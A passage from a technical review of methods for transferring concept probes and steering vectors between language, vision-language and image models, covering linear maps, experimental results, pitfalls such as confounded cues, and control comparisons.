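h_T = P_T u(x) + b_T

Here S is the source model and T the target. Solving the first equation for u(x) and substituting the result into the second gives

h_T = P_T P_S⁺ (h_S − b_S) + b_T

where P_S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P_S, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. The result is a linear map with a constant.

The map is exact only if the source keeps all the information that the target keeps. Suppose u(x) has three independent entries, the source keeps the first and second, and the target keeps the first and third. The map can carry a concept stored in the first entry, but it can't predict the third because the source has no information about it. So even if the theory is right, some concepts may transfer while others may not.

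#### Do the autoencoders' features line up?

Bello and colleagues tested whether the features of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, are linearly related. They used published sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each. A feature's vector had 2,304 numbers in the small model and 3,584 in the large one. They fitted a linear map from the large model's feature vectors to the small model's. The error (the square root of the summed squared differences) was about 114. Random matrices of the same shapes gave much larger errors, which Bello and colleagues call strong evidence of a linear relationship.

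An error of 114 may be no better than chance. Many sparse autoencoders give every feature vector a length of 1. If these autoencoders did too, the small model's 16,384 feature vectors have a combined size of √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 examples explains about 3,584/16,384, or 22 per cent, of the squared size even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. That leaves an error of 128 × √0.78 = 113. The random matrices may have produced a larger error only because their entries were larger.

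The fit also pairs feature 1 of one autoencoder with feature 1 of the other, feature 2 with feature 2, and so on, although the order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary. A fairer method would first run both autoencoders on the same texts and pair the features that respond alike.

#### Steering the large model from the small one

The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens of general text, pairing layers at a similar relative depth. They then chose three features from the small model's autoencoder (writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French) and used them to steer the large model. In one example, the steered model continued a passage by mentioning a dog-catcher, fleas and obedience training.

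They compared a map from the small model's activations to the large model's with a map from the autoencoder's coefficients straight to the large model's activations. The second steered more effectively, which they had expected because recovering the coefficients from the activations can lose information. For a single feature, the second map gives the change in the large model's activations that goes with a rise in that feature while the others stay fixed. This is slightly different from carrying a vector, because in effect the small model labels the texts and the regression finds a new vector in the large model.

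In another experiment, Bello and colleagues gave the large model questions with two options. They steered it with either its own vector for each task or the one carried over from the small model, and measured its preference as the difference between the two options' logits. The preferences under the two vectors correlated strongly across questions and differed little in size for most tasks.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because preferences differ between questions even without steering. Suppose the unsteered preferences on three questions are −2, 0 and 3. If one vector raises each by 1 and the other does nothing, the steered preferences still have a correlation of 1. The average squared difference would be 1, which would reveal the failure, but judging whether a difference is small requires comparing it with the result for a random vector.

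Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant to the carried vector, which the steering law leaves out. Suppose the map's matrix turns the vector for "more about dogs" into (1, 0) and its opposite into (−1, 0), and the constant is (0, 2). Adding the constant gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.6 instead of −1. The successful transfers suggest that the constant was small here or had little effect on the output, but it may matter more for other pairs of models.

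### Three models from different families

Sadeghi and Becker carried both probes and steering vectors between the same pairs of models, so their results allow the comparison that Chen and colleagues' results don't. Their models come from three families, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, which split text into tokens differently. They fitted the ridge maps to the activations at the last token of each of the 12,800 neutral texts. These texts were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half.

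They carried each probe by the probe law and each mean difference by the steering law, and compared it with the target model's own vector:

probe share = (AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

steering share = effect of the carried mean difference / effect of the target's own mean difference

For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has an AUROC of 0.88, the probe share is 0.38/0.46 = 0.83. For steering, they again compared vectors at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

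| From and to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

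Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target's above-chance performance. Carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, they kept a smaller share than the probe did. The quality of the map predicts these differences poorly. The maps into Gemma had the highest R-squared on both neutral text and the truthfulness texts, but truthfulness vectors carried into Gemma steered worst.

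#### How firm is the difference?

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to classify a share of at least 0.8 as strong transfer and one below 0.5 as weak. Only the probe transfers strongly for truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, while both the probe and steering transfer strongly for sentiment from LLaMA or Gemma to Qwen. The other nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because their steering shares lie between the thresholds, so Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency.

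AUROC also understates how much performance is lost by probes that start near its maximum. Another measure is the distance between the average scores of true and false answers, divided by the spread within each group. If the scores are normally distributed and a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of this distance, its AUROC falls only to about 0.90, so it keeps 84 per cent of its above-chance performance. Carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of this distance. By this measure, they beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, still including all six on truthfulness.

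The 12 cases come from only three models, so one model's peculiarities can affect eight of them. Because the maps fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral texts, some of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried a vector intermediate between the probe and the mean difference (at λ equal to ten times the average variance within the classes). For sentiment, it steered better than the carried mean difference in all six pairs, and when carried from Gemma to Qwen it had 1.2 times the effect of Qwen's own mean difference. For truthfulness, it did better only in the two pairs that carried it into LLaMA. So a low share for the mean difference doesn't mean that every vector for the concept transfers badly.

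#### Not knowing the answer

The tendency also held for a third concept, "unknown". Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times each and was allowed to say "I don't know". A question counted as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of the target's above-chance performance. The target probes were further from the AUROC ceiling here, which makes the comparison fairer, and the probes still transferred better in all six pairs.

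To test steering, the researchers measured how often a model switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" on questions where its wrong answers varied. LLaMA's own vector raised this rate by 44 percentage points, and the vector carried from Qwen raised it by 13. Across all pairs, the carried vectors produced 30 to 79 per cent of the gain from the target model's own vector. Agreement between the models on which questions they could answer was only moderate, so part of the loss may come from real differences in their knowledge.

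#### A vector that steers while pointing elsewhere

Gemma's mean-difference vector for truthfulness steers Gemma but barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.60), so carrying it into other models helps show what each law preserves. The vector had almost no steering effect in LLaMA and Qwen when carried by the probe law, but when carried by the steering law it had 62 per cent of the effect of LLaMA's own vector and 69 per cent of the effect of Qwen's.

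The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had about 70 per cent of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference vector, even though their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 (from LLaMA) and −0.02 (from Qwen). Sadeghi and Becker think that most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies in directions unrelated to sentiment.

An example with three neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose only the second neuron affects sentiment, Gemma's own vector is (3, 1, 0) and the carried one is (−0.3, 1, 4). Their cosine similarity is only 0.01, but a step of length 1 raises the second neuron by 0.32 along Gemma's vector and by 0.24 along the carried one, about three-quarters as much. Sadeghi and Becker found some support for this explanation in vectors nearer the probe, which put less weight on directions that vary widely within each class. The carried versions of these vectors did point partly the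 same way as Gemma's own.

### Emotions across models, stories and faces

The same mismatch between cosine similarity and steering appears in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026). Xing, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, which take both text and pictures and have about 8 billion parameters each. They made vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. Each vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all six, with the main directions of variation in neutral material removed.

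To connect two models, they fitted a rotation on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on neutral faces, with no emotion labels. They then added Ministral-3's vectors, made from faces, to Qwen3-VL's activations while it looked at new faces. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the emotion they were adding:

| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine similarity with Qwen3-VL's own | Change |
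|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | +4.96 |
| Ministral-3's, unmapped | about 0 | almost no selective effect |
| Ministral-3's, mapped using ImageNet photographs | 0.47 | +3.33 |
| Ministral-3's, mapped using neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 |

The mapped vectors also lowered the other five emotions. If only the part of each mapped vector along Qwen3-VL's own vector mattered, and the effect were proportional to it, the two mapped vectors should have produced changes of about 2.3 and 3.5. The changes were larger, which suggests that the rest of each vector also contributed or that the response levels off when the added vector is large. Either is possible, because the added vector was half as long as the average activation. Sadeghi and Becker used about a fifth of that relative strength in LLaMA and Qwen. But strength alone can't explain the result, since random vectors of equal length had almost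 no effect in Qwen3-VL.

A harder test used rotations fitted on pictures to carry vectors made from stories between models. In pairs that included Ministral-3, the mapped vectors' cosine similarity was only 0.18 to 0.29, yet adding them still raised the matching emotion and lowered the others, and subtracting them did the reverse. A similarity of 0.2 is low but far above chance, since two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. Even within one model, the story and picture vectors for the same emotion had similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, and both kinds steered about equally well.

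Xing and colleagues also compared the arrangement of the six vectors between models. For vectors from the same source, the median CKA was 0.99, but CKA is inflated when there are only six vectors in thousands of dimensions. A better measure correlates the similarities between pairs of emotions. Its median was 0.95 between models with the same source and 0.66 between sources in the same model. In one collection of faces, for example, disgust was closer to happiness and fear closer to anger than in the other sources. Changing the examples therefore altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. If researchers compare models using different examples for each, they could easily mistake an effect of the examples for a difference between the models.

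Finally, they averaged the aligned vectors from all three models and transferred the averages to two Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, that they had not used to compute the averages. The averages selectively steered both models, which makes it less likely that the transfers depended on a peculiarity of one pair of models.

### Maps that use many layers

All the maps so far connect one layer with one layer. Two models may do the same work at different depths, or spread over several layers in one and concentrated in another. Sudakov and colleagues therefore built MATCHA, which predicts every layer of the target from all the layers of the source. It has two parts:

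1. For each target layer, take a weighted average of the source layers. Layer 10 of the target might get 0.2 of layer 11, 0.5 of layer 12 and 0.3 of layer 13. The weights depend on the prompt.
2. Convert this average into the target's coordinates with a matrix and a small non-linear network, which are the same for all layers.

They trained the map on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first tested whether the activations predicted for a new prompt were closer to the target model's real activations for that prompt than to those for any other prompt. In a second test, they took a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions in the target model and applied it to activations mapped from the source model.

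The table gives the range of averages over three groups of pairs: models of similar size, larger to smaller, and smaller to larger.

| Map | Right prompt found | AUROC of carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression between layers at the same relative depth | 54–63% | 0.59–0.61 |
| Same pairing of layers, with MATCHA's second part | 69–76% | 0.65–0.66 |
| MATCHA | 81–85% | 0.66–0.69 |

For models of similar size, changing how the activations are converted raised the first score from 54 to 73 per cent, and learning which layers to combine raised it to 83 per cent. MATCHA's advantage was largest in transfers between model families. It was small for the probe, and in transfers from larger to smaller models it was no larger than the variation between training runs.

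The AUROCs are low, but we can't compare them directly with the shares that Sadeghi and Becker report. A share of 0.9 means that the carried probe does nearly as well as the target's own probe, which may itself do poorly. Wrong answers are also an unusual concept to transfer, since different models may get different questions wrong.

The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, with each target layer drawing on a band of neighbouring source layers. This pattern was less clear in pairs with Gemma. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence involves many layers, because keeping only the strongest source layer for each target layer made the predictions much worse. But they removed the other layers after training, when the second part of the map had adapted to mixtures of layers. The version trained with fixed layer pairs is a fairer comparison, and it shows a smaller gap.

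Another, less interesting explanation for a broad band of weights is that neighbouring layers share the residual stream and hold much of the same information, so many different mixtures of layers can predict the target about equally well.

A map like this is also less simple to use than a linear one. Because its weights change with the prompt and part of it is non-linear, a probe cannot be converted once and then used as an ordinary probe on the new model. Every input has to pass through the map, although this takes only about 0.06 milliseconds.

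### Words, pictures and rotations

Xing and colleagues restricted their maps to rotations and still transferred steering effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) examines how well a rotation can carry concepts between networks, including between language models and image classifiers. In that paper, a concept is an output word, such as "elephant", and its vector is the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

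To find it, Murphy and Brostow average, over many texts, the matrix of derivatives J that describes how the last layer's activations respond to small changes in the chosen layer. If u is the word's weight vector in the output layer, then

v = Jᵀu

This is an averaged gradient, so it follows the probe law, and steering with it has the same problem as steering with a CAV. The two laws agree for rotations, so rotations avoid the problem. They are also a strict test of how similar two models are.

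The researchers compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used debiased CKA to compare how 1,456 words are positioned relative to one another in each model. For models from different families, the CKA score rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. The output weights alone gave a score of 0.64, so much of the agreement, though not all, was already present in those weights.

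For steering, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 others. The rotation recovered 92 per cent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map, which suggests that, for these vectors, language models differ mainly by a rotation. The 92 per cent is measured against the unrestricted map, not the target's own steering effect, so it doesn't conflict with the lower shares that Sadeghi and Becker found.

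They then transferred word vectors into models that process images. In one case they took the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated the difference between them into Qwen3-VL-2B. When they added the rotated difference to the activations for a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed to "elephant", but only if they added it in the right part of the picture.

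Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 vision transformers trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. They fitted a rotation on almost 600 class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 classes they tested it on. Word vectors carried over by the rotation raised the score of the right class above almost all the others, and transfer in the opposite direction also worked.

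This is good evidence that the two kinds of model arrange the same categories in similar ways. However, the fit requires someone to match the classifier's "elephant" output to the word "elephant", whereas Sadeghi and Becker's maps need only shared texts. The result also provides little evidence about concepts that don't correspond to a single word or class, such as truthfulness.

### Why the results differ

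Linear maps have not worked well in every study. Bello and colleagues say that Oozeer and colleagues, who were studying the transfer of steering vectors at the same time, reported mixed or negative results for linear maps with a constant term and mainly used a non-linear map. Plain linear regression also did poorly in Sudakov and colleagues' comparison. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

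Model size may be a factor. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between families increased with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Sadeghi and Becker used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so their shares may be too high for models with a few hundred million parameters.

The amount and kind of fitting data also vary. The linear regression that did poorly was fitted on about 1,000 conversations, fewer than there are neurons in a layer, so it may have overfitted. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts and chose the ridge penalty on held-out ones. For the emotion vectors, maps fitted on faces worked better than maps fitted on the same number of general photographs, presumably because faces vary in ways that matter for emotion. A map fitted on material close to the concept may work well on similar material and poorly on other material, as Moayeri and colleagues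 found when they fitted maps to classify ImageNet.

The choice of layer can affect steering far more than probing. In LLaMA, the steering effect of the model's own truthfulness vector fell from 0.46 in layer 10 to 0.01 in layer 28, while the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.94 in layer 28. A researcher who chose layer 28 because probes work well there would find that steering with a carried truthfulness vector has almost no effect, even with a perfect map.

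The tests use different criteria for success. Bello and colleagues compare preferences under two vectors, Xing and colleagues measure the change in log-probability at a fixed strength, and Sadeghi and Becker match the vectors by how much they disturb unrelated text. Logits or probabilities may change without changing a model's answers.

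## What a successful transfer shows

Suppose a regression predicts network A's coefficients for "cow" from network B's activations, with a correlation of 0.9 on new photographs. It is tempting to conclude that B also has a concept of cows and uses it. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The vector or coefficient from A stands for a concept that A has.
2. B's activations predict it on held-out inputs.
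3. The prediction depends on what B has learned. The raw input, or the flexibility of the map, would not be enough.
4. B represents the concept itself rather than something that tends to accompany it.
5. B's output depends on the concept.

The regression score directly measures only how well the regression predicts on held-out inputs. In this section, a concept is a property of inputs, such as showing a cow, whether or not a particular network represents it.

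### Grass in place of cows

Take 200 photographs. Half show a cow, and 95 of those 100 cows stand on grass. The other half show no cow, and only five of them show grass. Network A has a neuron that is 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise. Network B has a neuron for grass and none for cows, and its "cow" output simply follows the grass neuron. The best linear prediction of A's neuron is

cow ≈ 0.05 + 0.9 × grass

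The correlation is 0.9 and the AUROC is 0.95. New photographs from the same source would give about the same figures, so a held-out test doesn't reveal the problem.

Steering, like the transferred probe, fails to reveal that B has no concept of cows. The map from A to B turns A's cow vector into a step of 0.9 along B's grass neuron. If the analyst adds this step to B's activations for an empty street, B's "cow" output rises.

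To test whether the transferred probe detects cows or grass, a researcher needs photographs of each without the other. The probe gives a cow on a beach a score of 0.05 and an empty meadow 0.95. On a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of cow and grass, present or absent, its scores have zero correlation with whether a cow is present.

### Testing the vector in its own network

A map between networks preserves a vector's faults. If network A's "cow" vector mostly responds to grass, predicting it perfectly from network B mainly shows that B has information about grass. To avoid this, researchers can first test the vector in A on examples where the concept varies separately from its usual surroundings, and check that changing the vector changes A's output. RSVC's replacement test performs the second check.

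The skin-cancer experiments by Rane and colleagues show how unreliable an untested vector can be. Ordinary CAVs gave the timestamp an importance of between 0.5 and 11 per cent, depending on the test set, although the classifier's training data contained no timestamps. Predicting such a CAV from a second network would have suggested that both networks shared the concept, even though the first had not been trained on it.

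### What a held-out score measures

Most transfer studies score their maps on held-out inputs, so this premise has the most support. This support is limited because the held-out inputs usually resemble the ones used for fitting. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, for instance, fitted neutral texts much better than texts about truthfulness.

The score may also measure something other than the concept. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a map converts one model's activations for 20 held-out questions into another model's space. The map succeeds on a question if the converted activation is closer to the second model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time. A map could pass this test by preserving only the topic of each question, which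 would not help with truthfulness because a true and a false answer to the same question share a topic. A better test uses pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and little else.

### Untrained networks and random maps

B computes its activations from the input, so they may support a good prediction even if B has learned nothing. For example, *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of particle-detector data, applied a linear classifier to the activations of a ResNet with random weights. The classifier scored 0.91, while always guessing the most common class scored 0.54.

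Untrained networks can also resemble each other. Mahner and colleagues matched dimensions across untrained vision networks and found an average universality of 0.22, about the same as the median for their trained networks. The two figures come from different comparisons, but they suggest that architecture and the images can produce considerable agreement without training.

An analyst can therefore repeat the regression from the raw input, from an untrained copy of B, and with random numbers as the target. McGrath and colleagues used raw inputs and random targets for chess. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used an untrained network as a control for transfer. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and carried them to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral. The table gives the AUROCs:

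| Concept | Qwen's own probe | Carried to Mistral | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Sentiment easily passes the comparison with an untrained network. For harmful content, the untrained network scores 0.13 above chance, almost half of Mistral's 0.27, so Mistral's score of 0.77 overstates how much its training contributes to the transfer.

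Fitting the map is also a form of learning, so it needs its own control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes measuring this "unwanted learning" by fitting a map from a randomly initialised network. The study with 20 questions instead compared its trained map with an untrained map of the same design. This control is weaker because an untrained map's output has no relation to the second model's coordinates, so it should fail regardless of how much the two models have in common.

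Random maps are more useful as a control for steering, where adding almost any large vector might change the output. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), vectors transferred by a fitted map moved the target model towards the intended concept in 212 of 216 cases. With a random map or no map, steering still beat the baseline in 12 of 35 cases, so beating the baseline is not enough to show that the fitted map transferred the concept.

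### Joining networks that use different information

The problem with cows and grass also occurs in real networks. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched pairs of networks together using a map trained to make the combined network give the right labels, rather than one fitted to activations.

Smith and colleagues joined a network trained only on plain patches in ten colours to one trained to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained the map between the two so that red patches would get the label "0", green ones "1", and so on. The combined network was 100 per cent accurate at every layer they tried, while the digit network alone was 99 per cent accurate on digits. The patches contained no shapes, so the colour network could not have passed on any information about digits.

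In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first network with noise. They made a random vector for each class, added noise to produce many variations of it, and mapped the results into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was below 5 per cent when the mapped vectors entered the classifier at the two earliest points tested, and between 97 and 100 per cent at the other points. The researchers also joined an ImageNet network to one that recognised birds by their songs. With the map just before the final layer, the combined network sorted pictures from ten ImageNet classes with 88 per cent accuracy.

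Smith and colleagues think this works mainly because the activations form well-separated clusters. A linear map with a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, provided the centres span enough dimensions, so it can put each cluster where the second network's later layers produce the desired label. Accuracy fell when they added more noise, which made the clusters overlap.

Regression on activations is a stricter test because it has to predict the second network's response to each input, though it can also mislead. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two ways of fitting a map, and Lee and Kondor cite recent work arguing that matching activations is more trustworthy.

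Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a network on small photographs in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. It did little better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it had learned almost nothing about cats or ships. They then used photographs with the added pixel to fit a map from this network's activations to those of a normally trained one. When they fitted the map at deep layers, the stitched network's outputs agreed closely with the normal network's. The pixel has the same role as the grass. Both networks' deep activations follow the class, one because of the pixel and the other because of the picture, so a regression can predict one network's activations from the other's.

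A map can use a cue that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched networks together using pixels that neither network had seen in training. Swapping the pixel patterns between classes reduced the agreement, so the map must have used traces of the pixels that survived the first network's layers.

#### A stricter way to fit the map

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a remedy that also takes account of what the first network ignores:

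1. For each photograph, start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations are almost the same as for the photograph.
2. Fit the map on these altered images.
3. Test the map on unaltered photographs.

For the network that relied on the pixel, an altered image can count as a "cat" if it has the right pixel, even if it shows no cat. The normal network responds to such an image quite differently than to a real cat, so the map learns the wrong targets and fails the test. Agreement between these two networks fell to chance. It fell less between normally trained networks that differed only in their random seed. As a check, the researchers trained a map on class labels alone. This worked about as well with the altered images as with the originals, so the altered images had kept the information that the first network used.

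Testing on altered images is the best available control for a map that relies on a correlated cue, but it may be too strict. Altered images can look nothing like photographs, and two networks that use the same features in photographs may respond differently to altered images. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the method against. They tested only image classifiers.

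When an analyst already suspects a cue, separating it from the concept in the test data is simpler. Kondapaneni and colleagues did something similar with the pink square, which appeared in only some patches of each photograph.

### When a probe carries over exactly

Lee and Kondor's theorems give conditions under which a probe transfers without any error. They first consider two models that produce the same output scores for every input. Let h₁ and h₂ be the models' final-layer activations, with the same number of neurons, and let L₁ and L₂ be the matrices that turn them into scores. Then

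L₂h₂ = L₁h₁, and so h₂ = L₂⁺L₁h₁

where L₂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L₂. If both matrices have full rank and the activations vary in every direction, L₂⁺L₁ is invertible. The two models' activations then differ only by a linear map, plus a constant if the scores include one. Real models don't have identical outputs, but Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose outputs are close. Both versions apply only to the final layer.

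Their theorem on transferring probes does not need the full activations to match. Suppose an analyst has a set of probes in each model. The rows of W₁ are the probes for model 1, so W₁h₁ lists their scores, and W₂ does the same for model 2. If W₁h₁ = W₂h₂ for every input, then any weighted sum of model 1's probes, W₁ᵀc, has the counterpart W₂ᵀc in model 2, because

(W₂ᵀc) · h₂ = c · (W₂h₂) = c · (W₁h₁) = (W₁ᵀc) · h₁

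In the general theorem, the scores need to match only after the analyst recombines the probes. The models can differ in any way that no probe detects.

For example, suppose model 1 has three neurons, for cows, grass and sky, while model 2's two neurons compute cow + grass and cow − grass. The probes for cows and grass are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in model 1, and (½, ½) and (½, −½) in model 2. Subtracting the grass probe from the cow probe gives the probe for "cow minus grass", which is (1, −1, 0) in model 1 and (0, 1) in model 2. A cow on a beach under a clear sky has activations (1, 0, 1) in model 1 and (1, 1) in model 2, so its score on this probe is 1 in both. A probe for sky can't be transferred this way, because it isn't a combination of the probes for cows and grass.

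The main assumption is that for every probe in model 1, model 2 already has one that gives the same scores. This is demanding, and it assumes most of what the analyst wanted to find out. The theorem shows that shared concepts make exact transfer possible, but not that a successful transfer implies shared concepts. Whether two probes match also depends on which inputs the analyst compares. In a collection where every cow stands on grass and no other picture shows grass, a cow probe in one model and a grass probe in the other would give the same scores.

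#### Concepts outside the set of probes

With real models, Lee and Kondor estimate the shared space from a limited set of probes and unlabelled inputs. This estimate can have a large error if some probes are nearly identical, such as "toxic" and "abusive", because small errors in their scores cause large errors in the direction that separates them.

The paper presents the method's failure to transfer concepts outside the set as an advantage. In a simulation, the method transferred a concept within the set with 99 per cent accuracy, but one outside it with only 52 per cent, near chance. An ordinary map between the full activations transferred both with 99 per cent accuracy. The pattern was similar for a probe for privacy violations, of which only 1.4 per cent lay within the space of the other probes. The probe had an AUROC of 0.68 when transferred to Mistral through the shared space and 0.93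 when transferred with the ordinary map.

Lee and Kondor argue that the ordinary map can hide a failure of coverage. But in the simulation both models contained the concept outside the set, so the ordinary map transferred it correctly. The method therefore shows which transfers the chosen probes support, but not that the others are false.

### A test based on behaviour

Even if B represents the concept, its later layers may not use it. RSVC's replacement test changes only network A, so testing whether B uses the concept requires changing B's activations. The steering experiments on language models did this, and Xing and colleagues also compared their emotion vectors with random ones.

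Lee and Kondor used transferred probes to choose among eight sampled answers from Mistral, which reduced the share of harmful prompts that it complied with from 74 to 58 per cent. This shows that the probes are useful, but not that Mistral relies on what they detect, because filtering a model's answers doesn't change its activations.

In Model Alignment Search, behaviour determines whether two networks match. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation for each network that gathers the activity relevant to behaviour into the first few coordinates. He then exchanges those coordinates between the networks:

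h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Q_A and Q_B are the rotations (with a scaling factor), and D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. B's remaining layers then run on h_B′.

Most of Grant's experiments use small networks that receive a series of symbols and must produce the same number of responses. Suppose A has counted five symbols and B two, and their rotated activations are (5, 1) and (2, 7), with the count in the first coordinate. The exchange gives B the activations (5, 7), so B should now produce five responses. Grant also makes exchanges from B to A and within each network. The final score is the accuracy on held-out exchanges in the direction where it is lowest.

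This is more restrictive than stitching. A stitching map replaces all of B's activations, so it can use activity in A that has no effect on A's behaviour, and it needs only one workable state for each response. In Grant's counting networks, stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, while the exchanges needed about four coordinates.

The method can also detect information that is present but unused. Grant compared a recurrent network, which carries a running count from one symbol to the next, with a transformer, which recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at each step. The two networks' activations looked similar according to CKA, but exchanging activations between them mostly failed. An analyst relying on CKA alone could have concluded that the two networks count in the same way.

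The result for larger models is less clear. Grant fine-tuned language models with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or non-toxic. Exchanges between two toxic models worked better than exchanges between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but exchanges between two non-toxic models worked no better than the mixed ones. Grant also says the method can't guarantee that the exchanged coordinates exclude irrelevant activity.

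Model Alignment Search would not necessarily detect the problem with cows and grass. A's cow neuron and B's grass neuron both control the "cow" output, so exchanging them makes each network produce the other's output. The test would succeed if the expected output were the source network's, but fail if it depended on whether the source photograph showed a cow. For a cow on a beach, for example, B's grass neuron would make A output "no cow". The networks in the counting tasks were more than 99.99 per cent accurate, so the two standards hardly differed there.

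### When a failed transfer proves little

A transfer can also fail even though both networks have the concept:

- B may encode the concept in a non-linear form. Lee and Kondor tested whether a small language model, Pythia-410m, represents subject–verb agreement. A weighted sum of probe scores for the subject and the verb had an AUROC of only 0.755, while a formula that multiplied two such sums reached 0.955. Agreement means that both words are singular or both are plural, which a sum can't express.
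- The fitting may have missed a good map. Smith and colleagues point out that a failed stitch doesn't show whether a suitable linear map exists. There may have been too few shared inputs, or too few in which the concept varied.
- The layer may be wrong. An early layer may not yet have formed the concept, and a late one may have discarded it.
- The analyst may have used the steering law for a probe, or the probe law for a steering vector.
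- The networks may share this concept but differ in others, so that the map fits poorly overall. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two networks count as similar only if there is a good map in each direction. That standard is stricter than an analyst needs for a single concept.

The most useful check is to fit a new probe directly on network B with labelled examples. If the new probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the problem is in the transfer. If neither works, B may lack the concept or encode it non-linearly.

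For interventions, the analyst should also check the procedure for inserting activations. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports such a check. Inserting the receiving model's own activations left its accuracy unchanged at 8.8 per cent (35 of 396 questions), so the procedure itself did no harm. Inserting random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero. These controls make the failure to transfer more credible, but the receiving model's low initial accuracy made it poorly suited to showing a successful transfer.

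### What transfer does to the weaknesses of concept vectors

The table lists the weaknesses of concept vectors within one network, followed by those that arise only in transfer.

| Weakness | Effect of transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The examples share more than the concept | Inherits | The map carries whatever the vector represents |
| Entanglement with a correlated concept | Worsens | The regression can also substitute a correlated concept from B |
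| Variation between fits | Worsens | The fitted map varies too |
| Dependence on the layer | Worsens | The result depends on a layer in each network |
| Dependence on position in the picture | Inherits | A vector for "stripes on the left" keeps that meaning |
| A good probe may be a poor steering vector | Inherits | Neither law turns a filter into a pattern |
| Dependence on how the neurons are scaled | Removes in part | The map adjusts for scale, but TCAV with a carried CAV still depends on it |
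| TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes | Removes | Transfer studies use correlations, AUROC or changes in output |
| Every network needs labelled examples | Removes | Labels for one network are enough to carry the vector |
| Discovered dictionaries are unstable and incomplete | Inherits | The regression predicts the coefficients of one dictionary |
| A readable concept may be unused | Worsens | The analyst needs evidence of use in both networks |
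| Linear methods miss non-linear concepts | Worsens | The concept needs a linear form in both networks |
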